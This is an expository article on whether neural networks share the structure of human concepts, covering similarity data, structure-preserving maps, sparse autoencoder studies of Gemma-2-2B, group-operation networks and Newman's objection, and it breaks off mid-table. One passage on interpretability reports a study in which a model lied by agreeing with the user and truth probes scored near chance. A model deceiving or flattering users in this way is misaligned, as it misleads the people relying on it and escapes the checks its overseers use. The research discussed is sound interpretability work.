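# Do neural networks share the structure of human concepts? Exact and approximate tests

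## What is compared: patterns of activation and the structure of human concepts

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the strengths of the connections between the layers, and nobody writes in any concepts by hand. Even so, inputs with related meanings often produce related patterns of numbers. Pictures of robins and eagles may produce patterns that are close together, while pictures of trout produce patterns farther away. Researchers in cognitive science, machine learning and philosophy have built several tests of whether such relations match the relations among human concepts. Every test needs a set of patterns from a network and a record of how people organise the same items.

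### Activation vectors and distance

Each layer consists of units, and for a given input, each unit has a number called its activation. The list of these numbers is the layer's activation vector. With two units, the vector is a point on a plane. More generally, n units give a point in n-dimensional space. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) calls this space the layer's state space. Its points and regions can be related in many ways. For example, two points can be closer to each other than two others are, or one region can be part of a larger one.

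The most familiar measure of how close two vectors are is straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. A common alternative is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which ignores their length. The two measures can disagree. For example, the vectors (1,0) and (10,0) are nine units apart but point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, a study of image networks, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) chose cosine similarity because it nearly always matched human choices at least as well as the dot product did. That is a reasonable basis for the choice, but it means the human data influenced how similarity was measured in the network.

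The layer matters too, since the same picture has a different activation vector at each one. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the last layers best matched human judgements about kinds of objects, whereas intermediate layers had worked better in earlier studies of how much a distorted image looks like the original.

With language models, researchers must also choose which vector to use, because the model produces one at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). To get a vector for "robin", they must pick a sentence, a token and a layer. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic computed one vector for each of 171 emotion words in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories per emotion, averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards,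 and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral text. The geometry of emotion they report describes these averaged vectors. Most of their analyses used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Researchers can also question a model without examining its activations. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked each of 77 language models about 35,000 questions of the form "which item is most similar to x: y or z?" and inferred from the answers how each model would arrange 128 everyday objects by similarity. They chose this approach because no general method tells a researcher which part of a model to examine, and because giving people and models the same kind of task makes the comparison fairer.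 The approach recovers the structure in a model's answers, which may differ from the arrangement of its activation vectors.

### Relational structures

A relational structure is a set of items together with the relations that hold among them. For example, the set might be a robin, an eagle, a trout and a shark. The relation "is the same kind of animal as" links the two birds to each other and the two fish to each other. The relation "differ less than" holds between pairs of animals and puts the six possible pairs in order. For instance, the robin and the eagle differ less than the robin and the shark. These two relations give the same four animals different structures, so we can't answer whether a network shares "the" structure of human concepts until we specify which relations count.

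The relations on the two sides need not be of the same type. Williams gives the example of place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each respond to one location. Cells for adjacent locations tend to have strong excitatory connections with each other, so a pattern of connections in the brain corresponds to a pattern of distances in the room. Distance between activation vectors could likewise correspond to difference in meaning. Williams defines a structural correspondence as a map that preserves such a pattern of relations; its exact forms are the homomorphism and the isomorphism.

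### How researchers measure human concepts

Researchers can't directly observe how human concepts are arranged, so they infer it from what people say and do. One of the older methods, which goes back to Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s, is to ask people to list a thing's features, such as that a robin has wings, sings and lays eggs. Researchers then treat two concepts as similar to the extent that they share features. A large collection of such lists is called a set of feature norms. The McRae norms, which *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) uses to evaluate models, cover 541 concepts and 2,524 features.

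The weakness of these norms is that people do not mention everything they know, so a blank next to "has a heart" under "trout" does not mean that anyone doubts trout have hearts. One remedy is to fix the features in advance and have people rate every concept on each. Binder and colleagues did this for 534 concepts and 65 attributes of experience, on a seven-level scale. The other remedy is to automate part of the work. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) took its features from human participants and used language models for the most laborious parts of the clean-up. *Seeing What Tastes Good* went further and filled in missing values synthetically for 1,854 concepts. Norms completed by a model are a problematic standard for testing other models, since some of the agreement may be between models rather than with people.

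Similarity ratings compare concepts directly, without describing their features. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) used ratings of pairs drawn from 93 colours, on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). Averaging over participants gives a dissimilarity matrix, a table with one number for every pair. The 93 colours form 4,278 pairs, but the 1,854 object categories of THINGS, a widely used database of pictures of nameable things, would form about 1.7 million. Participants would also differ in how they interpret the scale.

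Odd-one-out judgements don't use a rating scale. A participant sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two. The choice is easy with a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but harder with a knife, a table and a candelabra. *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler et al., 2024) defines the similarity of two objects in this task as the probability that people keep them together, averaged over all possible third objects. The third object provides context, so people may separate an eagle from a shark when the third object is a robin, but group them as predators when it is a rabbit.

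The THINGS collection holds 4.7 million of these judgements, from 12,340 people. They cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets of 1,854 objects, so researchers fill the gap by fitting an embedding, which assigns each object a list of numbers such that similar lists predict which objects people group together. The "human" structure in many comparisons is therefore a model of the human data, although a good one. The human data are also noisy. When 25 people judged each of 1,000 triplets, their answers varied so much that no predictor could match more than about 67% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

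An experimenter can give a network the same test by computing the similarity of each pair of activation vectors in a triplet. The item outside the most similar pair counts as the network's choice. Mahner and colleagues fitted embeddings to human choices and to those of an image classifier, VGG-16, and had two experts label the dimensions. The human dimensions were mostly about what a thing is or what it is for. The network's dimensions were much more often about appearance, such as round, green or stringy.

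In a related method called multi-arrangement, people drag pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect their similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues used two such data sets, one with 118 images and one with 144, each from 20 participants.

Taxonomies record a different relation, inclusion. For example, a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal. Image networks can be good at fine distinctions but poor at representing these broader categories. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that a standard image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because they shared texture, colour or background. They also collected odd-one-out judgements at separate levels of the hierarchy. Agreement between people was 89% when the triplet tested the boundary of a category, 66% when all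 three items came from a single category, and 62% when they came from broadly different categories. At the coarsest level, a network that reproduced the average human answer would be reproducing an answer on which people often disagree.

Some concepts also come with a scale that researchers can use in place of human judgments. Months have dates, cities have latitudes and longitudes, and colours have coordinates in systems such as RGB, which mixes red, green and blue light, or LAB, which aims to track perceived difference. These scales don't fully match human judgments. Kawakita and colleagues compared the ratings of people with typical colour vision to distances in LAB and found a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean the same order throughout). People with red-green colour blindness rated the same colours, and the correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.57. For colour at least,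 human structure therefore differs between groups of people as well as from the coordinates, so a network could be compared to more than one human structure.

### Human concepts, the world and text

A neural network's activations can be compared with a colour scale, which is meant to describe the world, or with a table of ratings, which describes people's judgements. A language model's activations may also match the structure of the text it learned from. The world, human judgements and the text often share the same structure, so a match with one can be mistaken for a match with another.

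The way people group animals can differ from how the animals are related. Most people would put the trout with the shark, since both are fish. But a trout is more closely related to a robin than to a shark, because the line that led to sharks split off before the ancestors of trout and robins diverged. A network would share the human concept if it grouped the trout with the shark, so one that grouped animals by descent would fail a test against human ratings.

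The structure of text is easier to overlook, and it can do a surprising amount by itself. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word purely from how often words occur near each other. Let P(i,j) be the probability that words i and j turn up in the same stretch of text, and P(i) and P(j) their separate probabilities. The learned vectors are determined by a table whose entries are approximately

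M(i,j) = log [ P(i,j) / (P(i) P(j)) ],

which is positive when the two words keep company more often than chance would have it. Suppose now that for the twelve months M depends only on how far apart two months are in the year, and falls off smoothly with that distance. Each row of the table is then a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. A table of this kind breaks down into waves that run around the year, and the strongest is the wave with one cycle. It has a cosine part and a sine part, so the m-th month gets the coordinates cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), up to a common factor, and the months lie on a circle.

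Karkada and colleagues found that circle in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of large language models. The same approach explains the curve on which historical years lie and the map-like layout of the US states. The circle remained when they blanked out every entry for a pair of months, because so many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are associated with a season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one among major and minor chords that produces the circle of fifths from music theory.

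A circle of months in a language model could thus reflect the calendar, the way people think of the year, or just the statistics of the word "April". The same doubt applies to the emotion vectors. Their main axis correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, but Sofroniew and colleagues note that a simple embedding of the emotion words might show similar structure. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) largely supports this. In the open model Gemma 2 27B, the correlation was 0.72, and much of the geometry was already present in the vectors that the model looks up for each word before it processes any context. This was not true of arousal, the difference between calm and agitated emotions.

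Telling the candidates apart requires cases where they diverge. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears of it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland but right about what people write. The same problem arises for image networks, where the candidates are the things pictured and the look of the pictures.

The answer matters to interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internals. A direction in activation space labelled "honesty" helps an overseer only if it relates to other concepts, such as lying and flattery, as the human concept does. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activation vectors. When the model lied by changing its answer to agree with the user, the classifiers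 scored about 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5.

### The four-animal example

A small example with invented numbers lets us compare the tests on the same data. Suppose people have rated how different the four animals are, with higher numbers for greater difference, and a network has a layer with two units. The layer's activation vectors are robin (0,0), eagle (2,0), trout (0,5) and shark (3,5). The distance between two animals is the straight-line distance between their vectors. Cosine similarity would not work here because the robin's vector is zero and has no direction. The eagle and the shark differ by 1 on the first unit and by 5 on the second, so the distance between them is √(1 + 25), or about 5.10.

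| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| robin–eagle | 3 | 2 |
| trout–shark | 4 | 3 |
| eagle–shark | 6 | 5.10 |
| robin–trout | 7 | 5 |
| eagle–trout | 8 | 5.39 |
| robin–shark | 9 | 5.83 |

The tests described later use exact structure-preserving maps, maps that allow some mismatch, and representational similarity analysis, which correlates the two columns of numbers. They also include matching without the animals' names, linear probes that predict human labels from the vectors, and interventions that change the vectors to see whether the output changes accordingly.

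## Exact structure-preserving maps and what they find in a trained network

An exact test has a yes-or-no answer. A researcher chooses relations between human concepts and a corresponding relation in the network for each, then pairs every concept with something in the network. The pairing passes if, whenever a chosen relation holds between concepts, the corresponding relation holds between their counterparts. Mathematicians distinguish several kinds of structure-preserving map by how much structure each must preserve.

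### Kinds of exact map

Let A be a set of items with a relation R, and B another set with a relation S. Let f be a map that assigns a member of B to each member of A. For example, A could be the four animals and B their activation vectors.

| Map | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphism | if R(x,y), then S(f(x),f(y)) | Related items go to related items. Several items may go to the same place. |
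| Order-preserving map | if x ≤ y, then f(x) ≤ f(y) | A homomorphism in which both relations are orderings. |
| Embedding | f is one-to-one, and R(x,y) if and only if S(f(x),f(y)) | Different items stay different and unrelated items stay unrelated. B may have members left over. |
| Isomorphism | an embedding that reaches every member of B | The two structures match completely, in both directions. |
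| Isometry | distance in B between f(x) and f(y) = distance in A between x and y | Every distance stays the same. |

(This sense of "embedding" differs from the one in "word embedding".) The conditions also apply to relations among more than two items. For example, "differ less than" compares one pair of animals with another, so it involves up to four animals.

In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, the philosopher Corey Maley argues that isomorphism is too strict a requirement for most representations. Suppose a thermometer covers 0 to 100 °C and its column moves only in whole centimetres, from 0 to 100. There are 101 heights and infinitely many temperatures, so the two sets can't match one-to-one. But a higher temperature never produces a lower column, so the map from temperatures to heights preserves order. Maley treats the loss of detail as the thermometer's resolution.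 The direction of the map matters because each temperature has one height, but each height fits a range of temperatures.

In his reply, *Formats of representation in large language models*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory accepts that homomorphism is the better notion but defines it with "if and only if". This is stricter than Maley's condition, and for orderings it rules out the thermometer. If 20.2° and 20.4° both give a column of 20 cm, the first height is at least as great as the second, so the two-way condition would require 20.2 to be at least as great as 20.4. The table therefore uses the one-way condition. Its weakness is that a homomorphism can preserve a relation and still be uninformative. If a network gave all four animals the same vector, the map would preserve "is the same kind of animal as", since every vector is close to itself.

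### The four animals

The human relation is "is the same kind of animal as", and the network relation is "is less than 4 units from". The vectors for the robin and the eagle are 2 units apart, those for the trout and the shark are 3 units apart, and every bird's vector is at least 5 units from every fish's. Two animals are therefore of the same kind if and only if their vectors are less than 4 units apart. This makes the map from animals to vectors an isomorphism onto the set of four vectors. The map is also an embedding into the whole plane, where most points correspond to no animal.

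If the cut-off is raised from 4 to 5.05, the robin and the trout also count as close, because they are exactly 5 apart. Animals of the same kind still go to close vectors, so the map from people to the network is a homomorphism. The map in the other direction isn't, because it sends a close pair of vectors to a bird and a fish. The network is the same, and only the relation chosen to stand for "same kind" has changed.

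The order of the distances is a harder test. People rated the eagle and the shark as less different (6) than the robin and the trout (7), but in the network the eagle and the shark are farther apart (5.10 against 5). The six pairs of animals can be compared with each other in 15 ways, and although the order matches in the other 14, this one mismatch means the network fails an exact test.

An isometry requires the distances themselves to be equal, and no network could achieve that with these ratings. People rated the robin and the eagle 3 apart, the eagle and the shark 6 apart, and the robin and the shark 9 apart. Since 3 + 6 = 9, straight-line distances would place the eagle on the line between the other two. People also rated the trout 7 from the robin and 8 from the eagle, which would put it about 12.2 from the shark, but they rated that pair 4 apart. Adding units to the layer or rescaling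 the ratings would not help. The test fails because of how people used the rating scale, regardless of what is in the network.

Exact agreement on order is very unlikely in real data. The study by Kawakita and colleagues has 4,278 pairs of colours, which allow about 9.1 million comparisons between pairs, and participants don't fully agree with one another. Exact tests are more promising for relations that have no exceptions, such as inclusion (every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s").

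### Formal concept analysis

Formal concept analysis is a mathematical method for organising things by inclusion. According to the survey *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024), Rudolf Wille introduced it as an attempt to rebuild lattice theory around concepts. The method starts from a table that records which objects have which attributes.

A formal concept pairs a set of objects, called the extent, with a set of attributes, called the intent. The intent contains exactly the attributes that all the objects share, and the extent contains exactly the objects that have all those attributes. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026) points out that more general concepts have more objects and fewer attributes. The concepts form a lattice when ordered by inclusion of their extents, so any two have a largest concept below both (their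 meet) and a smallest concept above both (their join).

Suppose the attributes of the four animals are feathers, fins and being a top predator. The robin has feathers, the eagle has feathers and is a top predator, the trout has fins, and the shark has fins and is a top predator. This table gives seven formal concepts: all four animals, the two birds, the two fish, the two top predators, the eagle alone, the shark alone, and an empty concept, since no animal has all three attributes. The robin alone is not a concept, because the eagle also has feathers, the robin's only attribute. The eagle has two parents in the lattice, the birds and the top predators, whereas in a tree it could have only one.

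### Mapping human concepts into the units of a sparse autoencoder

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to a language model, treating inputs as objects and internal units as attributes, to test whether a map from human concepts to the model's units is close to an isomorphism. The model was Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. The units came from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of many units, few of which are active at once. Researchers train them hoping that their units will correspond to recognisable concepts more often than the original network's units do.

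The inputs were 168,964 tokens from the model's vocabulary, all made of English letters, some with a space in front. Zhang and colleagues put two example lines before each token, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and recorded the activation vector at the token after layer 12. They passed these vectors through 36 autoencoders from the public benchmark SAEBench. Half were ReLU autoencoders, in which a unit is active ("fires") whenever its score is positive. The other half were Top-K autoencoders, in which only the K units with the highest scores can fire. Each autoencoder had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 units, and the average number of active units per token ranged from 18 to 694.

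The human side consisted of 1,628 concepts, each a set of tokens. They included the 26 first letters, 319 two-letter prefixes and 1,101 three-letter prefixes, along with concepts such as "has a leading space". Only 47 involved the meaning of words. These came from 16 handwritten lists, such as weekdays, colours and animals, and from four broader groups, such as "time", which contains both weekdays and months.

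To place a concept in the lattice, Zhang and colleagues looked for units that fire on at least 70% of its tokens, which they call covers. The smallest cover is the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall, and the set of tokens it fires on is the concept's node. For "s", for example, the smallest cover is the most specific unit that still fires on most words beginning with s. A concept has no node if it has no cover or if its smallest cover fires on more than half of all tokens. They also used the 70% threshold for inclusion, counting one set as inside another if at least 70% of its members are.

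Classical formal concept analysis would instead take the tokens on which all the covers fire. This works badly when each unit misses a few tokens. In a toy example from the paper, a concept has five tokens and three covers. One cover fires on all five tokens and the others on four each, but only three tokens activate all three covers. For the 26 letters, the intersection no longer contained the letter itself in 84% of cases with Top-K autoencoders and 99% with ReLU autoencoders. Using the smallest cover reduced these failures to a few percent.

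With a strict threshold instead of the 70% one, the test of exact structure would be uninformative. Suppose a unit counts as a cover only if it fires on every token of the concept. Any unit that fires on all words starting with "s" also fires on all words starting with "st", so "st" has every cover that "s" has. Adding covers can only shrink their intersection, so the region for "st" must lie inside the region for "s". This would be true of any network, including an untrained one. The result is also of little use because a letter typically has about 6,000 tokens, and a unit that misses even one doesn't count. Zhang and colleagues found that in 96% of nested pairs the larger concept had no node under the strict rule. Almost every concept went to the top of the lattice, much as the four animals could all go to one vector. Under the 70% rule the inclusion isn't guaranteed, so whether it holds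 depends on the data.

### How much of the human hierarchy survives

The human concepts contain 1,614 pairs in which one lies inside the other, which gives 58,104 cases across the 36 autoencoders. The smaller concept's node was properly inside the larger one's in only 0.8% of cases. In 39%, the two concepts had the same node. In 29%, neither node contained the other, and in 30%, the larger concept had no node. In 0.4%, the larger concept's node was properly inside the smaller one's.

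| Nested pair | Pairs | Properly nested | Merged | Not nested | Larger concept has no node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-letter prefix in letter ("st" in "s") | 11,484 | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| Control: equally many random words from the letter | 11,484 | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| Three-letter prefix in two-letter prefix | 39,636 | 0.9% | 39.4% | 32.3% | 27.0% |
| Word list in group (weekdays in "time") | 396 | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
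| Control: equally many random words from the group | 396 | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| All pairs, without controls | 58,104 | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 30.1% |

The figure of 0.8% counts only proper inclusion, in which the two nodes must differ. If the relation is "inside or equal to", pairs merged into one node also count as successes, and the map preserves about 40% of all pairs, or 58% of those in which the larger concept has a node. Merging keeps the order but loses the distinction between the two concepts. Nearly nine-tenths of the pairs involve prefixes, so the overall figure is weak evidence about weekdays or colours.

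The random-subset controls help to explain the pairs that are no longer nested. Zhang and colleagues replaced each two-letter prefix with a random set of the same number of words, all with the same first letter as the prefix. Only 1.4% of these sets were no longer nested, compared with 27% of the prefixes, so small size alone doesn't explain the prefix failures. The words in a random set share only their first letter, so the set usually stays in that letter's node, whereas words with a real prefix share something else that can move them to a different node.

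The node of a letter represents a slightly different concept, roughly "this letter is near the start". For example, the node of "b" also contains "getBean" and "listBox". Each letter's node held between 25% and 90% of the tokens with that letter in second place only, but at most 27% of those with it in neither of the first two places. A prefix such as "tw" can therefore belong to the nodes of both "t" and "w". When this happens, the prefix is placed under the smaller node. In one of the smaller autoencoders, the node of "w" fired on 5,138 tokens and the node of "t" on 10,347, so "tw" ended up under "w", although every "tw" word starts with "t". In the same autoencoder, "wa" merged with "w". Like the eagle, a prefix can have two parents, which a map from a tree cannot represent.

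The word lists had by far the highest share of properly nested pairs, at 12%, but they did worse than the prefixes on the share of pairs not nested at all, which was 60%, compared with 13% for random subsets of the same groups. Weekdays and months often had units of their own, but those units were outside the node of "time". The map usually gave unrelated concepts different nodes. Only 0.3% of letter pairs and 1.1% of word-list pairs shared a node.

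An isomorphism of lattices must preserve more than inclusion, and the other properties were preserved no better. It must also send the meet of two concepts to the meet of their nodes. For concepts such as "starts with s and has a leading space", this happened in 0% to 4% of the cases where both parts had nodes. Single units almost never matched such combinations, but pairs of units sometimes did. In 36% of the autoencoders, the tokens that activated both the leading-space unit and the capital-letter unit were a good match for "has a leading space and a capital".

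The last test mapped each human concept to its node, then mapped the node back to the smallest human concept that contains most of it. Only 0.3% of concepts returned to themselves, about 180 cases over all the autoencoders, although 6% of letters did. Another 37.5% came back as broader concepts, and none as narrower ones. Zhang and colleagues regard the concepts that returned to themselves as the isomorphic part of the map, since they match units one-to-one in both directions.

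Some of the structure also depends on how many units an autoencoder allows to fire. In the largest Top-K autoencoders, with 40 active units per token, the unit for a letter fired only 41% of the times that a more specific unit for that letter fired. With 160 active units the figure was 91%. With 640 it was 99%, but a typical letter unit also fired on most words beginning with about eight other letters. A researcher who examined only one of these settings could conclude that the model's concepts were unrelated, arranged in a hierarchy or mixed together, depending on the setting.

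The same study challenges a common explanation of why general units fail to fire. In feature absorption, a unit for words that begin with "s" does not fire on some of them, and another unit fires and carries the information instead. None of the 7,067 absorbing units that Zhang and colleagues found lay inside the letter unit, although researchers usually describe an absorbing unit as a more specific concept inside the general one. One absorbing unit accounted for 306 of the 682 s-words that the main "s" unit missed in one autoencoder. It fired on "st" anywhere in a word, including in "estanding", so the two concepts overlap but neither contains the other.

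### From the units back to human concepts

The results were better in the other direction, starting from the network's units. For each unit, Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest broader unit that contained it. They gave the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 examples from inside and outside each unit's set of tokens and asked for a short rule describing the difference. In a separate query, the model used only that rule to decide which unseen tokens belonged to the set. A pair of units passed if the broader unit's rule covered the narrower unit's tokens and the narrower unit's rule excluded the broader unit's other tokens.

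When the broader unit fired on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of pairs passed. For example, the units for Reuters and CNN were both inside a unit for news media. The share fell to 32% when the broader unit fired on between 1% and 10% of tokens, and to 3% when it fired on more than 10%. Control pairs, in which a different unit of the same size replaced the broader one, never passed. But the 70% figure comes from only 40 pairs, and 87% of the units that lie inside another lie inside one of the very broad units. Most inclusions among units therefore do not relate a kind to a broader kind.

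Pairs of units sometimes matched concepts that neither unit matched alone. Of 120 pairs that fired together much more often than chance, 31% had an overlap that a short rule described well. For example, one unit fired on forms of "add" and another on verbs of arranging and sorting, and their overlap consisted of verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete". A human hierarchy built in advance probably would not contain that category, so a test that starts from human concepts would miss it.

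Rules written for units led back to the same unit in 46% of cases, compared with 0.3% for round trips that began with human concepts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal. A language model can describe almost any set of tokens, but an autoencoder has a fixed number of units. The two directions also used different sets of concepts.

These results do not support firm conclusions about Gemma-2-2B. The study used isolated words in a spelling task, so it could find only concepts that such a task brings out. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and added some of the checks after seeing the first results. Most importantly, they mapped human concepts into autoencoder units rather than into the network's own activation vectors. A linear classifier trained directly on those vectors identified the first letter with 95.8% accuracy, yet only 5% of letter nodes closely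 matched their letter. The network therefore had information about first letters that single autoencoder units did not isolate.

Nesting among units can also appear where the human concepts have none. In an experiment with artificial clusters of points whose labels had no hierarchy, the shape of the regions in which units fired produced one by itself. The regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, compared with 70–73% in the other direction.

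### Networks trained on group operations

The low scores for letters may well come from the autoencoder's training, which favours accurate reconstruction with few active units. Firing both a general and a specific unit for the same word uses an extra unit. Vague human concepts can't explain the scores, because "starts with s" is precise. Training puts much more pressure on a network to preserve a structure when the network would give wrong answers without it. This is true of small networks trained to carry out the operation of a mathematical group, and researchers have claimed to find an exact algebraic map inside them.

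A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. One member, the identity, changes nothing when combined with another, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and how a longer combination is bracketed doesn't matter. The hours of a clock form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called S5, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. A structure-preserving map on a group must preserve the three-place relation "a combined with b gives c".

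A representation of a group is a homomorphism ρ that assigns a matrix to each member so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices, or ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). On a clock with n hours, for example, the matrix for hour k can be a rotation by 2πk/n. Its entries are the same sines and cosines that put the months on a circle, and adding hours corresponds to adding angles. The basic representations, from which all others can be built, are called irreducible.

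Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to predict ab from a and b, and argued that they use such a homomorphism in three steps:

1. The network turns a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Its hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

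The trace of a representation's matrix is largest for the identity. If c = ab, the product in the third step is the identity matrix, so the right answer gets the highest score. For the clock, the score is 2cos(2π(a + b − c)/n), which peaks when c is the sum of a and b.

Chughtai and colleagues' main network learned S5. Its input vectors could have used 120 dimensions but used only 17. The theory predicts this number for a network that uses two representations, the "standard" one, whose matrices have 16 entries, and the "sign", which is a single number, 1 or −1. After a change of coordinates, the team recovered the standard matrices for ab from the hidden layer with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. That is much closer to exact than anything in the autoencoder study, but the matrices for ab accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the relevant units. Most of the rest depended on a or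 b separately. When the team removed the part that matched the matrices for ab, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that depended on a or b alone made no difference.

Networks trained on the same group from different random starting points could all combine rearrangements correctly, but they often learned different representations, and so used different maps to do it. Finding a homomorphism in one network is therefore not enough to predict which one the next network will have.

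Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same kind of network on S5 and on the rearrangements of six objects, and reached a different conclusion. They found neither the standard matrices in the weights nor any sign that the network multiplied them. Instead, nearly every hidden unit divided the group into cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one. In S5, for example, the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 3 form a coset.

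Suppose a unit helps determine whether ab, meaning b followed by a, moves object 1 to place 5. This happens exactly when b moves object 1 to some place k and a moves whatever is in place k to place 5. One part of the unit's input depends only on where b moves object 1, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The other part depends only on the place from which a moves an object to place 5, and has the same values with the opposite sign. The two parts add up to zero exactly when the two places are the same. The unit's output isn't enough to show this, because it is also zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs other units with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of an object with a place, are enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects.

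The two explanations disagree about whether the network's hidden layer contains a homomorphism other than the sign, which both include. The sign is 1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The sign of ab is always the sign of a times the sign of b, so the sign is an exact homomorphism from the 120 rearrangements to two numbers. Apart from trivial cases, no other division of S5 into the cosets of a subgroup gives a homomorphism, because the cosets of a and b don't determine the coset of ab. If Stander and colleagues are right, the network preserves the whole operation only by combining many tests.

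They also showed that much of the earlier evidence fits both the matrix and coset explanations. For example, the network's scores rise and fall with the trace, but counting the cosets that ab and c share would produce the same pattern. Changing the network gave them more specific evidence. Reversing the signs of both inputs left accuracy at 100%, as the coset explanation predicts, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%. Replacing the units' usual response with the absolute value, so that negative sums also count, made the error even smaller. The matrix explanation gives no reason to expect this.

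Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. The standard four-dimensional matrices of S5, written ρ(a) for a group element a, shuffle five evenly spaced vectors just as the group shuffles five objects. Wu and colleagues found that, up to scale, a unit's input from a is uᵀρ(a)v, where u is one of the five vectors and v is fixed. The weights therefore do contain the matrices. But because ρ(a) only shuffles the five vectors, uᵀρ(a) is always one of them, so the input has at most five values and is constant on cosets. The same formula thus explains what each team had seen.

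Wu and colleagues also proposed measuring how complete an explanation is by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. If the explanation leaves out something important, the program can prove only a low minimum. The program built from their own explanation ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on S5. Neither of the earlier explanations alone gave a useful guarantee. The program could not guarantee 95% accuracy for the other 55% of networks, so their explanation is incomplete even for this small, fully defined task.

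*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines why training produces these representations. It analyses the training of two-layer networks mathematically, using a version of the Fourier transform for groups, and connects what the networks learn to the group's irreducible representations. The analysis depends on knowing the group's full algebra in advance, and no comparable description exists for most human concepts.

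## Why a structure-preserving map can be too easy to find

The tests on Gemma-2-2B and on the group networks used relations, such as "fires on a subset of the tokens", that researchers had chosen for a reason. If any relation is allowed, a structure-preserving map always exists, whatever the network has learned. The mathematician Max Newman made this argument in 1928 against a theory of Bertrand Russell's. It is now the best-known objection to the idea that brains, pictures or language models represent things by sharing their structure.

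### Newman's objection

Russell held that perception corresponds in structure to the external world, and that this structure is all we can know about the world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that such knowledge would be almost empty. With a network in place of the external world, the argument runs as follows:

1. A relation is a set of pairs (or longer lists) of items. For example, "is the same kind of animal as" is the set of all pairs of animals of the same kind.
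2. Any set of pairs counts as a relation, even if nobody has a word for it and no process depends on it.
3. If the network has at least as many items as there are concepts, we can pair each concept with a different item.
4. We can then collect the counterparts of every pair of related concepts. This set is a relation on the network's items, and the pairing preserves the human relation in both directions.

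In symbols, if R is the human relation and f is the pairing, the new relation is S = {(f(x), f(y)) : R(x,y)}. Since f is one-to-one, R(x,y) holds if and only if S(f(x), f(y)) holds. The claim that *some* relation in the network has the structure of human concepts is therefore true of every network with enough items, including an untrained one, so it shows only that there are enough items. The claim is even less informative for activation vectors, because a layer with just two units has infinitely many possible vectors.

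In the example of the four animals, the network has little effect on whether we can find a structure-preserving map. Suppose we swap the vectors of the eagle and the shark, so that the eagle is at (3,5) and the shark is at (2,0).

| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Distance after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| robin–eagle | 3 | 5.83 |
| trout–shark | 4 | 5.39 |
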